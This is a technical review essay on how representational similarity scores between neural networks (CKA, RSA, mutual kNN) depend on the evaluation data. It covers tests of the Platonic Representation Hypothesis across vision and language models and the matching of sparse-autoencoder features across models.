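When the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each group, the training objective made the largest difference. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and those between image-text and supervised models were the least consistent. Architecture made little difference, and model size made somewhat more.

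They suggest that supervised and image-text models learn features tied to the categories in their labels or captions, and that these features generalize poorly to images without those categories. Self-supervised models don't have to learn such categories, so their features may suit a wider range of images. They also offer two explanations that are less favorable to self-supervised models. The layer they used for these models may be further from the final task than the layers they used for the others. The self-supervised models also learned from extremely varied tasks, which might make their similarities look more consistent.

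That last possibility deserves more attention than the paper gives it because, as with the questionnaire items, a correlation depends on how widely the underlying quantity varies. Suppose each dataset adds independent noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the underlying similarities in one group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between two datasets is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 in another group, the correlation is only 0.5, although the noise is the same.

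A similar effect probably lowers the correlations for the image-text models. These models are all highly similar, so their scores have a narrow range. Their correlations are lower than those of the self-supervised models, even though the scores of some image-text pairs are among the most stable in absolute terms.

The same issue affects a follow-up test with six anchor models, two for each objective, chosen to control for architecture and size. The researchers compared each anchor with all the models in each group. The similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent for every anchor. With linear CKA, this was true even of supervised and image-text anchors. This could be because self-supervised models have unusually general features, or because they are more varied, so that some are close to any given anchor and others far away. Reporting the spread of scores in each group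 alongside the correlation would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Training data is the other confound, as the researchers acknowledge. Sixteen of the self-supervised models and 21 of the supervised ones were trained on the same 1,000-category version of ImageNet, so the comparison between those groups is fairly clean. But none of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet, and only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets. Image-text and supervised models, the least consistent combination, therefore differ in both objective and training data, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

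In an appendix, they tried to isolate the effect of training data by comparing four architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the scene-trained models were more consistent across datasets. So training data matters, at least when it is narrow, although four models make only six pairs, and a correlation over six points is very noisy.

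Some details depend on the similarity measure. RSA gave the same pattern as linear CKA. With a narrow-kernel version of CKA, which mainly compares close neighbours, the training objective was still the main influence. But with this version supervised pairs were more consistent than image-text pairs, and models trained on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet were more consistent than those trained on the 1,000-category version, which reverses the order found with linear CKA. The researchers argue that a model needs finer detail to distinguish more categories, and that fine detail dominates a comparison of neighbours.

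### Which datasets stand apart

Rankings were usually similar between datasets of the same type, and less so between datasets of different types. Rankings from the aircraft photographs and the two medical datasets agreed with almost no others. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the unusual visual structure of these images, which also differs from one medical field to another. ImageNet's rankings were somewhat inconsistent with those from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain low-resolution pictures.

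For self-supervised models, only the aircraft dataset stood out from the others. For pairs of one image-text model and one supervised model, similarity rankings were more consistent between two datasets with many categories than between a dataset with many categories and one with a single domain.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which describes winning entries to a competition on comparing representations, suggests why a single domain makes a difference. It argues that CKA mixes up agreement about which category an image belongs to with agreement about how individual images within a category relate. When a dataset covers many categories, the differences between categories dominate the score, and any competent classifier gets those roughly right. Among the models studied, those with the lowest capacity were the most similar under CKA. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the broad categories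 and exposed differences between architectures.

The broad category corresponds to $s$ in the earlier example, since it varies a lot across ImageNet and not at all across photographs of dogs. But the two studies don't fully agree. If a narrower dataset exposes disagreement, supervised models should be less alike on Pets than on ImageNet, and some of them are more alike. This may be because Pets still has a broad division between cats and dogs, or because a fine-grained dataset sometimes removes a feature on which models disagree, which raises the score. Whether the score rises or falls depends on which features the new images hold constant, so narrower data doesn't always give lower similarity.

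Pairs of models seem to have several similarities, one for everyday objects and others for more specialized images, rather than a single underlying one. Correlations between datasets are high within a type of dataset and lower between types. If there were a single factor and all datasets were equally noisy, the correlations would all be about the same. Unequal noise could explain why the aircraft dataset correlates weakly with all the others, but not why the datasets cluster by type. Fitting a factor model to the 23 lists of scores would test this directly.

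### How many comparisons a correlation of 0.756 leaves reversed

A correlation between datasets supports no claim about absolute scores, and it can also hide a lot of reordering. If the scores on two datasets follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that two randomly chosen pairs of models swap places is

$$P(\text{reversal})=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

At the mean correlation, $r=0.756$, the answer to which of two model pairs is more similar would reverse on the second dataset in 23% of comparisons. The 2,016 model pairs give about 2 million such comparisons, so roughly 460,000 would reverse. The share rises to 28% at one standard deviation below the mean correlation (0.632) and falls to 16% at one standard deviation above (0.88). Random orderings would give 50%.

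Most reversals are between pairs that had similar scores on the first dataset. The same assumptions give the probability of a reversal for a known gap on that dataset.

| Gap on the first dataset, in standard deviations of the scores | Chance that the order reverses on the second |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% |

Real scores aren't normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide. But they suggest that a claim such as "A is closer to B than to C" is fairly safe if the gap is at least two standard deviations, and close to a coin toss if the gap is a quarter of one.

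A high correlation between datasets can also come entirely from differences between clusters of models. Suppose half of the model pairs are from the same family and have an average similarity of 0.7, while the other half are from different families and average 0.3. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their order on one dataset is unrelated to their order on the other. The overall correlation is still 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 (the variance between the halves divided by the total variance), which is higher than the average that Ciernik and colleagues found. A researcher could safely say that models in the same family are more alike, but a ranking of pairs within a family wouldn't carry over to the other dataset.

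The separate results for each training objective partly address this, since the correlations among self-supervised models alone are high. But those 20 models include five from DINO, four from its successor and three from MAE, so there are clusters within this group too. A stricter check would be to keep one model per family and measure how far the correlation falls.

The average of 0.756 also depends on the choice of datasets. Three of the 23 are subsets of ImageNet, which is also on the list, and two more are the closely related CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A list with more medical and satellite images would probably have given a lower average. The standard deviation of 0.124 measures how much the correlation varies between pairs of datasets on this list, not the margin of error for datasets in general.

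This is decent evidence that broad similarity rankings of vision models carry over between sets of everyday photographs, but weak evidence that fine-grained rankings do, or that any ranking carries over to very different images.

### Similarity and behaviour

Ciernik and colleagues also asked whether models with similar representations perform similarly. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations. Then, for each pair of models, they compared the difference in accuracy with the pair's CKA.

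On datasets with a single domain, such as flowers or pets, similarity between models had a strong negative correlation with the gap in their accuracy, so more similar models had more similar accuracy. The exception was SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. ImageNet had the weakest relationship of all 23 datasets, and many pairs of models were accurate on it but dissimilar. The researchers think that models can succeed in several ways when images have varied backgrounds and many categories, whereas telling flowers apart requires particular features. They add that some of the models were trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that work only there.

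The claim that similar models perform alike therefore holds on some datasets and barely holds on others. But changing the dataset in this experiment changes both the images used to measure similarity and the task used to measure accuracy. The relationship could be weaker on ImageNet because CKA measures something different there, or because ImageNet classification is a different kind of task. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that keeps the task fixed and varies only the probe dataset.

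Accuracy is also a crude summary of behaviour, since two models can both be right 80% of the time and make entirely different mistakes. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compares 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Seventeen of these contain altered versions, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, of images from the same 16 everyday categories. The other three pose new tasks with textures, flowers and faces. On each dataset, the paper checks whether pairs of models with similar representations also behave alike, using several measures of behaviour that mostly compare errors.

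Agreement with behaviour depended heavily on the similarity measure. Averaged over the datasets, the correlation was 0.70 for the Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear predictivity (how well a regression predicts one model's activations from the other's) and 0.22 for canonical correlation analysis. Results for individual datasets varied around these averages. The behavioural measures agreed with each other more than the representational measures did, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.58 respectively.

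The figure of 0.58 is lower than the 0.756 that Ciernik and colleagues found between datasets. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the kind of similarity measure can reorder pairs of models at least as much as changing the images.

Clusters may also inflate the correlations with behaviour. Some of the 19 models are untrained networks with random weights, which behave very differently from trained ones. Procrustes, linear CKA and RSA were best at separating trained from untrained models, and they also agreed best with behaviour. Much of the 0.70 correlation could therefore come from this easy distinction. A correlation computed only on trained models would be more useful to anyone choosing between two of them.

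### Few tests on language models

There are few comparable tests on language models. Recent studies show that scores change with the text, but they mostly report averages over all pairs of models.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with RSA on controlled sets of sentences. The average score was 0.48 for varied sentences, 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning in different words, and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. In another experiment, the score was 0.38 for lists of words without sentence structure and 0.31 for lists of made-up words, both lower than for natural sentences.

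They also recalculated RSA with only nearby sentences included. On web text, the score fell from the ordinary 0.53 or so to about 0.10 when each sentence's neighbourhood held 0.5% of the dataset. The models match in which sentences they place far apart, but much less in which of two similar sentences they place closer to a third. A dataset of closely related texts may therefore rank models differently from a broad sample of the web.

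The difficulty of the probe problems can also affect similarity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran 14 language models on 800 problems and sorted the problems by how many models solved them. Mean CKA was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it was instead lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they say this explanation needs independent testing. Each group contained only about 200 problems, and the groups within a single subject were smaller. The formula they give is the standard one for linear CKA, which overestimates similarity when there are few inputs, so different group sizes may account for part of these gaps.

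These averages don't show whether the rankings stay the same across datasets. The mean score could fall from 0.48 to 0.33 with every pair of models keeping its rank, or with the ranks changing greatly.

The closest equivalent to the test on vision models is a study of 23 language models by Potter and colleagues, who scored the similarity of 276 pairs on four text datasets and correlated the scores between datasets. Agreement between WikiText and GSM8K was relatively low, as it was between the more distant kinds of image. However, 23 of the 276 pairs match a model with itself. These pairs tend to score high on any text, so including them in a correlation would inflate the apparent agreement between datasets about different models.

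Their behavioural evidence suits the question better, because the models played the same games and only the probe dataset changed. Pairs of more similar models cooperated better in all four games, whichever dataset supplied the similarity scores. They also produced fewer distinct responses in all four writing and brainstorming tasks. The researchers contrast this with the dataset dependence that Ciernik and colleagues found.

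The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a game where two players each demand a share of a dollar, raising similarity from 0 to 1 increased earnings by 29.9% when similarity was measured on WikiText, and by 13.7% to 16.2% when it was measured on the other three datasets. The estimates are uncertain enough that the researchers see no difference between datasets, but the gap could also come from differences in the scale of the CKA scores. If CKA values are twice as spread out on mathematics problems as on encyclopedia text, the same relationship gives half the increase per unit of CKA.

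## Vision and language models: does convergence survive larger and different evaluation sets?

The main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that better language models are more similar to vision models when researchers compare them on pairs of images and captions. Six papers from 2026 tested how much this trend depends on the number of pairs, the captions and the correction for chance.

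### The hypothesis and its evidence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge on one representation of reality, even when their training objectives and kinds of data differ. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

They also derive exact convergence in an idealized world. Suppose training teaches a model to tell observations that occur close together from observations that don't. Under mild conditions, its representations $f$ end up satisfying

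$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $c$ is a constant. If a beach and a gull occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Now suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. Images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same distances between events.

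Real captions leave out most of an image, and a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires a one-to-one pairing. They suggest that with less informative inputs, models will converge only as far as the shared information allows.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures agreement with mutual kNN, the average fraction of nearest neighbours that two models share. Among 78 vision models run on 1,000 photographs of places, those that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks agreed more with each other. For the comparison between vision and language models, the paper used 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, set $k=10$, and kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Agreement reached only 0.16. The paper leaves open whether this score reflects strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with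 major differences still to explain.

The trend was sensitive to the measure from the start. Huh and colleagues also used a version of CKA that compares only close neighbours, then gradually widened the neighbourhood to cover all 1,024 pairs. The trend became less clear as the neighbourhood grew.

### Neighbours in a fuller set

*Back into Plato's Cave* kept the 1,024 pairs as queries but drew the neighbours from much larger sets, first one million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from the web. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. When $k$ grew with the set to always cover the nearest 1% of the images, agreement stayed about the same.

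For example, the query might be a photograph of a Fiat facing left, with a caption that names the car.

| Item in the set | Distance from the query in the vision model | Distance from the query in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo seen from behind | 5 | 5 |
| Dog | 8 | 9 |
| Church | 9 | 8 |
| Volvo facing left (added later) | 1 | 4 |
| Fiat seen from behind (added later) | 4 | 1 |

With only the first three items, the nearest neighbour in both models is the Volvo seen from behind, so agreement at $k=1$ is perfect. When the other two are added, the nearest neighbour becomes the car in the same pose for the vision model and the car of the same make for the language model. Agreement at $k=1$ drops to 0, although no distance has changed. Agreement at $k=2$ is still perfect, because the two new cars are the two nearest neighbours in both models.

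Increasing the evaluation set from 1,024 to one million pairs also raised the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour, from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. In the small set, some nearest neighbours had little to do with the query but ranked first in both models because the set contained nothing closer.

The researchers used pairs of models of the same kind to check whether any two models would disagree more on a larger set. At $k=1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on 59% to 62% of the neighbours at every set size, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on 35% to 45%. Those are easy controls, since two sizes of one model have much in common. But agreement also fell far less than in the vision-language pairs when the researchers paired DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP, which has a different training method. Agreement at most halved in the controls,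 while between vision and language it fell about fiftyfold.

A rough calculation shows that shared categories alone could produce both a stable score when $k$ is 1% of the set and a collapse when $k$ is fixed. Suppose two models share 100 equally large categories and nothing else, so each arranges the images within a category in its own way. If $k$ is 1% of the set, it equals the size of a category, so each image's neighbours are the rest of its category and the models agree almost perfectly at any set size. If $k$ stays at 10, each model picks 10 images out of the same $n/100$, and the expected agreement is about $1000/n$, which is 0.1 with 10,000 images and 0.001 with a million.

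The trend with ability follows the same pattern. On one million pairs, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2 than weaker ones did at $k=n/100$, but not at $k=10$. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original evidence was for coarse agreement. The researchers found the same fall at fixed $k$ and the same stability at 1% when they compared language models with a video model and an audio model on sets of up to 100,000 pairs.

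### A finer comparison, not only a larger one

Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed $k$ on a larger set compares the models at a finer scale, so part of the fall comes from the change of scale. Their main tool is a theorem they call the crossing law.

In model A, a boundary can be drawn around an input's 10 nearest neighbours. Model B arranges the inputs a little differently, so some of those neighbours end up outside the boundary and some other inputs end up inside. Under the law, the expected number of replaced neighbours differs from the expected number of crossings by at most the square root of half the expected number of crossings. With 4 expected crossings, the expected number of replaced neighbours is between 2.6 and 5.4 out of 10.

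Adding inputs at the same $k$ brings the $k$-th nearest neighbour closer, so the same disagreement between the models can change more of the neighbour set. Suppose $k = 10$ and the two models' distances typically differ by 1 unit. If the tenth neighbour is 20 units away, only inputs near that distance can enter or leave the set, but if it is 1 unit away, almost any of the neighbours can be replaced.

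Shi and colleagues measured this on 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. For vision-language pairs, median agreement at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They summarize each type of pair by its slope, the exponent with which agreement changes as the set grows. The last column gives the share of agreement left after the full 64-fold increase, calculated from the slope.

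| Pair | Median slope | Agreement left |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models from different random seeds | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 2% |

They also found that the ratio of $k$ to the size of the set largely determines the score. At the same ratio, scores with $k=100$ were within 4% of those with $k=10$, but scores with $k=1$ differed by up to 19%. A mutual kNN score of 0.135 at $k=10$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the set.

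The change of scale explains why the score moved, but I think the disagreement is still real. The Pythia pairs went through the same change, and their scores barely fell. A finer comparison lowers agreement only if the models already differ at that scale, and the original 1,024 pairs were too sparse to show those differences. Shi and colleagues claim only that the fall comes "at least partly" from scale. They had also planned to test the crossing law's predictions on held-out data, but no estimator they tried passed a preliminary check, so the law is supported by its proof and not by that test.

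The same paper orders criteria of agreement by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The table lists the criteria from strongest to weakest.

| What the models must agree on exactly | Equivalent score |
|---|---|
| All distances | None of the common scores |
| All distances, up to a common scale | Linear CKA of 1 |
| The order of all distances | None of the common scores |
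| Each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | Mutual kNN of 1 |

The Platonic hypothesis belongs in the top row because its idealized models have all the same distances, but its main evidence comes from the bottom row. Models can share every neighbour and still differ on every criterion in the rows above. Shi and colleagues call the full ordering of criteria a lattice because some criteria are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. They argue that the 2026 papers reach conflicting conclusions because those papers use criteria from different places in the lattice.

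### Correcting for chance

Larger language models might also score higher partly by chance, because they are wider and have more layers. Gröger and colleagues checked this with their shuffling correction.

If $s$ is the best score over all pairs of layers with the right captions, and $\tau$ is a threshold that only about 5% of the best scores with shuffled captions exceed, the calibrated score is

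$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration can reverse a ranking. If a small language model has a best CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20, their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the small model now ranks higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual kNN. A version of CKA that compares distances only between close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

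These "local" neighbourhoods again cover about 1% of the set, so the result doesn't show that models agree on fine detail.

Shi and colleagues object to how the correction treats the best layer. CKA's chance level differs between layers, unlike that of mutual kNN, so the threshold mostly reflects the layers that vary along the most directions, which may not be the layers that match best. For example, if a model's best layer has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.05, and another layer has a CKA of 0.25 and a chance level of 0.20, the threshold for the whole model is about 0.20 and its calibrated score is 0.25. Calibrating the best layer alone would give 0.37.

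They tested four families of language models. Each trend below is the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend vanished or reversed in the families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, using either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

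Their case has weak points too. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, which can be ordered only six ways, so even a perfect trend could easily be due to chance. They also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed, to −0.88. So the mismatch between the best layer and the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

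Preprocessing may matter even more. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each representation to length one. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, skipping the clipping changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the mutual kNN trend from 0.84 to −0.92. In that family, even the neighbour trend that remains after calibration depends on the clipping.

Calibration works as a test of whether two models are more alike than chance. It is less convincing for comparing models of different sizes, because the zero point changes with the model. Debiased CKA avoids most of this problem because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. Calibration changed its trend by no more than 0.06 in each of the four families.

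*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the Aristotelian hypothesis, arguing that models' agreement about which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, the paper connects all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models share. This overlap still grew with model ability after calibration, and the trend flattened only when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so most of this "global" agreement is agreement about nearest neighbours.

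### Several captions for one image

Every set so far paired each image with one caption. Outside such sets, an image can have many good captions, and a caption can fit many images. Even in the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images have more than one caption.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, mutual kNN at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as the researchers added 12 generated images for each caption. When they instead added captions, up to 11 per image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008. They had already removed duplicate entries, so repeated copies of a caption can't explain this drop.

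The cause is mostly the way the score compares neighbours. When a caption has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of each image in the vision model are often other images of the same caption. The language model has only one entry for that caption, so the caption's nearest neighbours must be other captions. The score counts this as disagreement, even if both sets of neighbours are reasonable.

With more images per caption, linear CKA on the same representations stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59. So the large-scale arrangement of the two models relative to each other was nearly the same, and only the neighbour count had changed. This also shows the limits of the ordering by strength, under which a perfect CKA guarantees perfect neighbour agreement. Here, a CKA above 0.6 went with about 1% neighbour agreement.

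### Better captions and newer models

*Back into Plato's Cave* also tested whether the trend with ability holds for models that did not exist in 2024. It fitted a line to the 19 original language models and used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer ones with DINOv2. The line predicted worse than the newer models' average agreement for four tests of knowledge and reasoning, but better for two tests closer to ordinary language modelling. Among the newer models, higher reasoning scores mostly no longer came with higher agreement.

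Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions affected the results. They correlated the scores of 21 language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the models' agreement with the vision model DINOv3 on several image sets. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of models.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| WIT: short, noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
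| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of the length | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |

The last row is the most informative because it keeps the same images and only shortens the captions. The trend barely weakened, so caption length alone doesn't explain it. The proposed explanation, that captions have to be clean and informative, may well be right, but the images also differ between datasets, and the ranges overlap a lot. Every row uses the same models, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the ranges suggest. Still, 21 models are too few to establish that the trend is stronger on DOCCI than on WIT.

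A correlation of 0.46 means that better models tend to agree more with the vision model, while the failed predictions mean that agreement rises less than the old line implied. These findings can both be true if the curve flattens, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The correlation also depends on the choice of test. On DOCCI, agreement correlated at 0.73 with a science test but not significantly with school mathematics.

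Shorter captions lowered the scores but left the order of the model pairs largely the same, much as broad rankings of vision models carry over between similar sets of photographs. On COCO and DOCCI, separately trained vision and text models reached a mutual kNN above 0.3, well below the roughly 0.5 between two models of the same kind. CLIP scored lower still, even though its training explicitly aligns images with captions, so a low neighbour score is compatible with a useful match between images and text.

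More detailed captions raise the measured similarity between vision and language models, but only up to a point. *Back into Plato's Cave* replaced the original Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions and found that RSA between the two kinds of model rose from 0.48 with short descriptions to 0.64 with long ones, levelling off at around 250 words. The original captions were poor enough to reduce agreement even between language models. Two from different families had an RSA of 0.75 on them, compared with at least 0.92 for language models on the generated descriptions. Even with 500-word descriptions of a million images, mutual kNN still fell as the evaluation set grew.

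### Captions as noisy measurements

Five people who describe the same photograph will mention different things. A language model's representation of one caption therefore mixes the scene with one person's choice of words. Psychologists know this problem from questionnaires and have had a formula for it since Spearman's work in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x\,R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of each one's variance that isn't noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the image measure has a reliability of 0.9 and the caption measure has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then $0.8\times\sqrt{0.45}=0.54$. With the same models and images, averaging five captions per image raises the caption measure's reliability to 0.83, by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the observed correlation to 0.69.

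Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, extends this to linear CKA. If several captions exist for each scene, one can separate the covariance that comes from the scene, $B$, from the covariance that comes from the particular caption, $W$. The observed CKA is then the CKA between the scene parts multiplied by one reliability factor for each model. With $r$ captions averaged, the language model's factor is

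$$A(r)=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}$$

It grows towards 1 as $r$ increases. If each model had a single neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation, and the formula would reduce to the square of Spearman's.

Kutlu tested the method with DINOv2 and 16 language models on 3,200 COCO images and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. Using two captions per clip, the method predicted the CKA that averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions would give, with an average error of at most 0.004. Spearman–Brown predictions were about 0.01 too low. The check is impressive because the results could easily have contradicted the method's predictions.

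The correction changed the ranking of models. A small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher raw CKA than every 7-billion-parameter language model, but after correction it fell behind the Pythia family on the video clips. This can happen when models differ in reliability. If one model has a true CKA of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.8, and another has a true CKA of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.5, their observed scores are 0.40 and 0.30.

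On both datasets, raw CKA fell as Pythia models got larger, mostly because the larger models represented different captions of the same scene less consistently. Shi and colleagues found that CKA rose with Pythia model size on Wikipedia captions, although they computed it differently and used the best pair of layers. After Kutlu's correction, the trend with size still depended on the dataset.

The raw ranking still has some use, because sensitivity to wording is a real property of a language model, and someone who will only have one caption per image may care about the uncorrected score. The corrected score also has a limit, because it treats the annotators' shared tendencies to mention or omit things as part of the scene. It measures agreement with the average caption that people would write under the same instructions, which may leave out much of what is in the image.

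Extra captions can raise or lower a similarity score. Averaging them raises CKA because the noise cancels, but adding each one as a separate entry lowers mutual kNN because the entries crowd out other neighbours.

### Differences between the models and changes in the instrument

To attribute a lower score to the models, you need a control that undergoes the same change. Adding captions lowered mutual kNN, but CKA and RSA stayed flat on the same representations, so the metric caused that drop. Larger evaluation sets also lowered mutual kNN, but scores for pairs of similar models stayed fairly stable, so this drop does reflect a difference between vision and language models.

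Other results show the same difference with the size of the set unchanged. On ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, vision-language pairs reached 83% to 92% of the CKA between two vision models, but only 51% to 58% of the RSA. RSA gives more weight than CKA to directions with little variance. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only the three leading directions of each model, and 0.55 with all directions. The additional directions were consistent within each model and shared between similar models, so they were not noise.

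Shi and colleagues compared 136 vision-language pairs and found that, after a straight-line fit between the two models' squared distances, nearly all of the remaining difference was in how the models arranged the inputs. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. This is evidence against the idea that the models fully converge on the order of the distances and differ only in how they stretch them.

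| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Mutual kNN falls when images have several captions | The instrument |
| A model's rank changes after the correction for noisy captions | The instrument, combined with the model's sensitivity to wording |
| The CKA trend disappears after calibration | Unsettled, because it depends on the choice of layers and preprocessing |
| Gains in agreement level off for newer language models | Probably the models, though captions and the choice of test matter |
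| Mutual kNN at fixed $k$ falls on larger sets | The models differ in fine detail, and a larger set makes this visible |
| Agreement stays below that of similar models even with long captions | The models |

Vision and language models shared coarse structure on every set in these studies, from Wikipedia images to everyday scenes and video. Convergence on a single representation would also require agreement on fine detail, and current evidence suggests that this is lacking. The tendency for agreement to rise with model ability is fairly well supported for coarse structure, but its strength depends on the captions and on the test of ability, and it disappeared on a million pairs at fixed $k=10$.

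## Matching dictionary features on different comparison data

Feature matching depends on the inputs, just as similarity scores do. You can measure how much by keeping both models and both dictionaries fixed and changing only the text on which you compare feature activations.

### Pairing features by when they fire

The usual method pairs each feature with the one in the other dictionary whose activation correlates best with it across tokens. If $a_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ in the first dictionary on every token, and $b_j$ lists those of feature $j$ in the second, the score of the match is

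$$\rho_i=\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}(a_i,b_j)$$

*Towards Universality* (2024) uses 1 million tokens of web text to apply this method to Pythia, a transformer language model, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each dictionary has 24,576 features, so matching a single pair of layers takes about 600 million correlations. The result depends on which model you start from, because a feature's best match in the second model may correlate better with another feature in the first.

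Features can't be matched across models just by comparing their directions, without any text. A direction is a list with one number per neuron, and the two models' lists can have different lengths. Pythia's 70-million-parameter version has 512 neurons per layer and the 160-million version has 768, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even with equal widths, the same feature can have different directions. In the toy example with the cat, the dog and the truck, model B was a copy of model A rotated by 90 degrees, so the same feature would point in perpendicular directions in the two models.

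Feature directions can be compared directly within one model. Lan, Torr and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same small model and paired their features by direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, 2024, the first version of the matching study described near the start). *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches features between layers of one model using only the dictionaries' weights, so it needs no comparison data. Comparing directions between two models would first require a map from one activation space to the other, and fitting that map takes data.

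Correlating activations token by token also requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. Lan and colleagues only compared models that do. Ognev and colleagues avoid this requirement by extending a short window of tokens in each model until all the windows contain the same text. This failed for only 9 of about 11,500 passages from English web pages. Seven failures came from Khmer, Lao and Hebrew text and two from long strings of digits, so the method might discard much more of a dataset in Khmer.

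### The three levels for a matched pair

Suppose a feature in model A has activation $a$ and its partner in model B has activation $b$. A simple description of how they relate is

$$b=\max(0,\;\lambda a+\nu)$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope and $\nu$ is the offset. The maximum is there because these activations can't be negative. If the offset is negative, B's feature starts to fire only when $a$ exceeds $-\nu/\lambda$. With a slope of 2 and an offset of −1, that threshold is 0.5. If the offset is −3 on legal contracts, the threshold there is 1.5, and a weak mention that activates both features on web text would activate only A's feature on a contract.

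| Level | What stays the same on every dataset | What you can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The partner | Both models have this feature |
| Metric | The partner and the slope | One passage raises the feature twice as much as another in both models |
| Scalar | The partner, the slope and the offset | The feature is more active, or fires more often, in one model than in the other |

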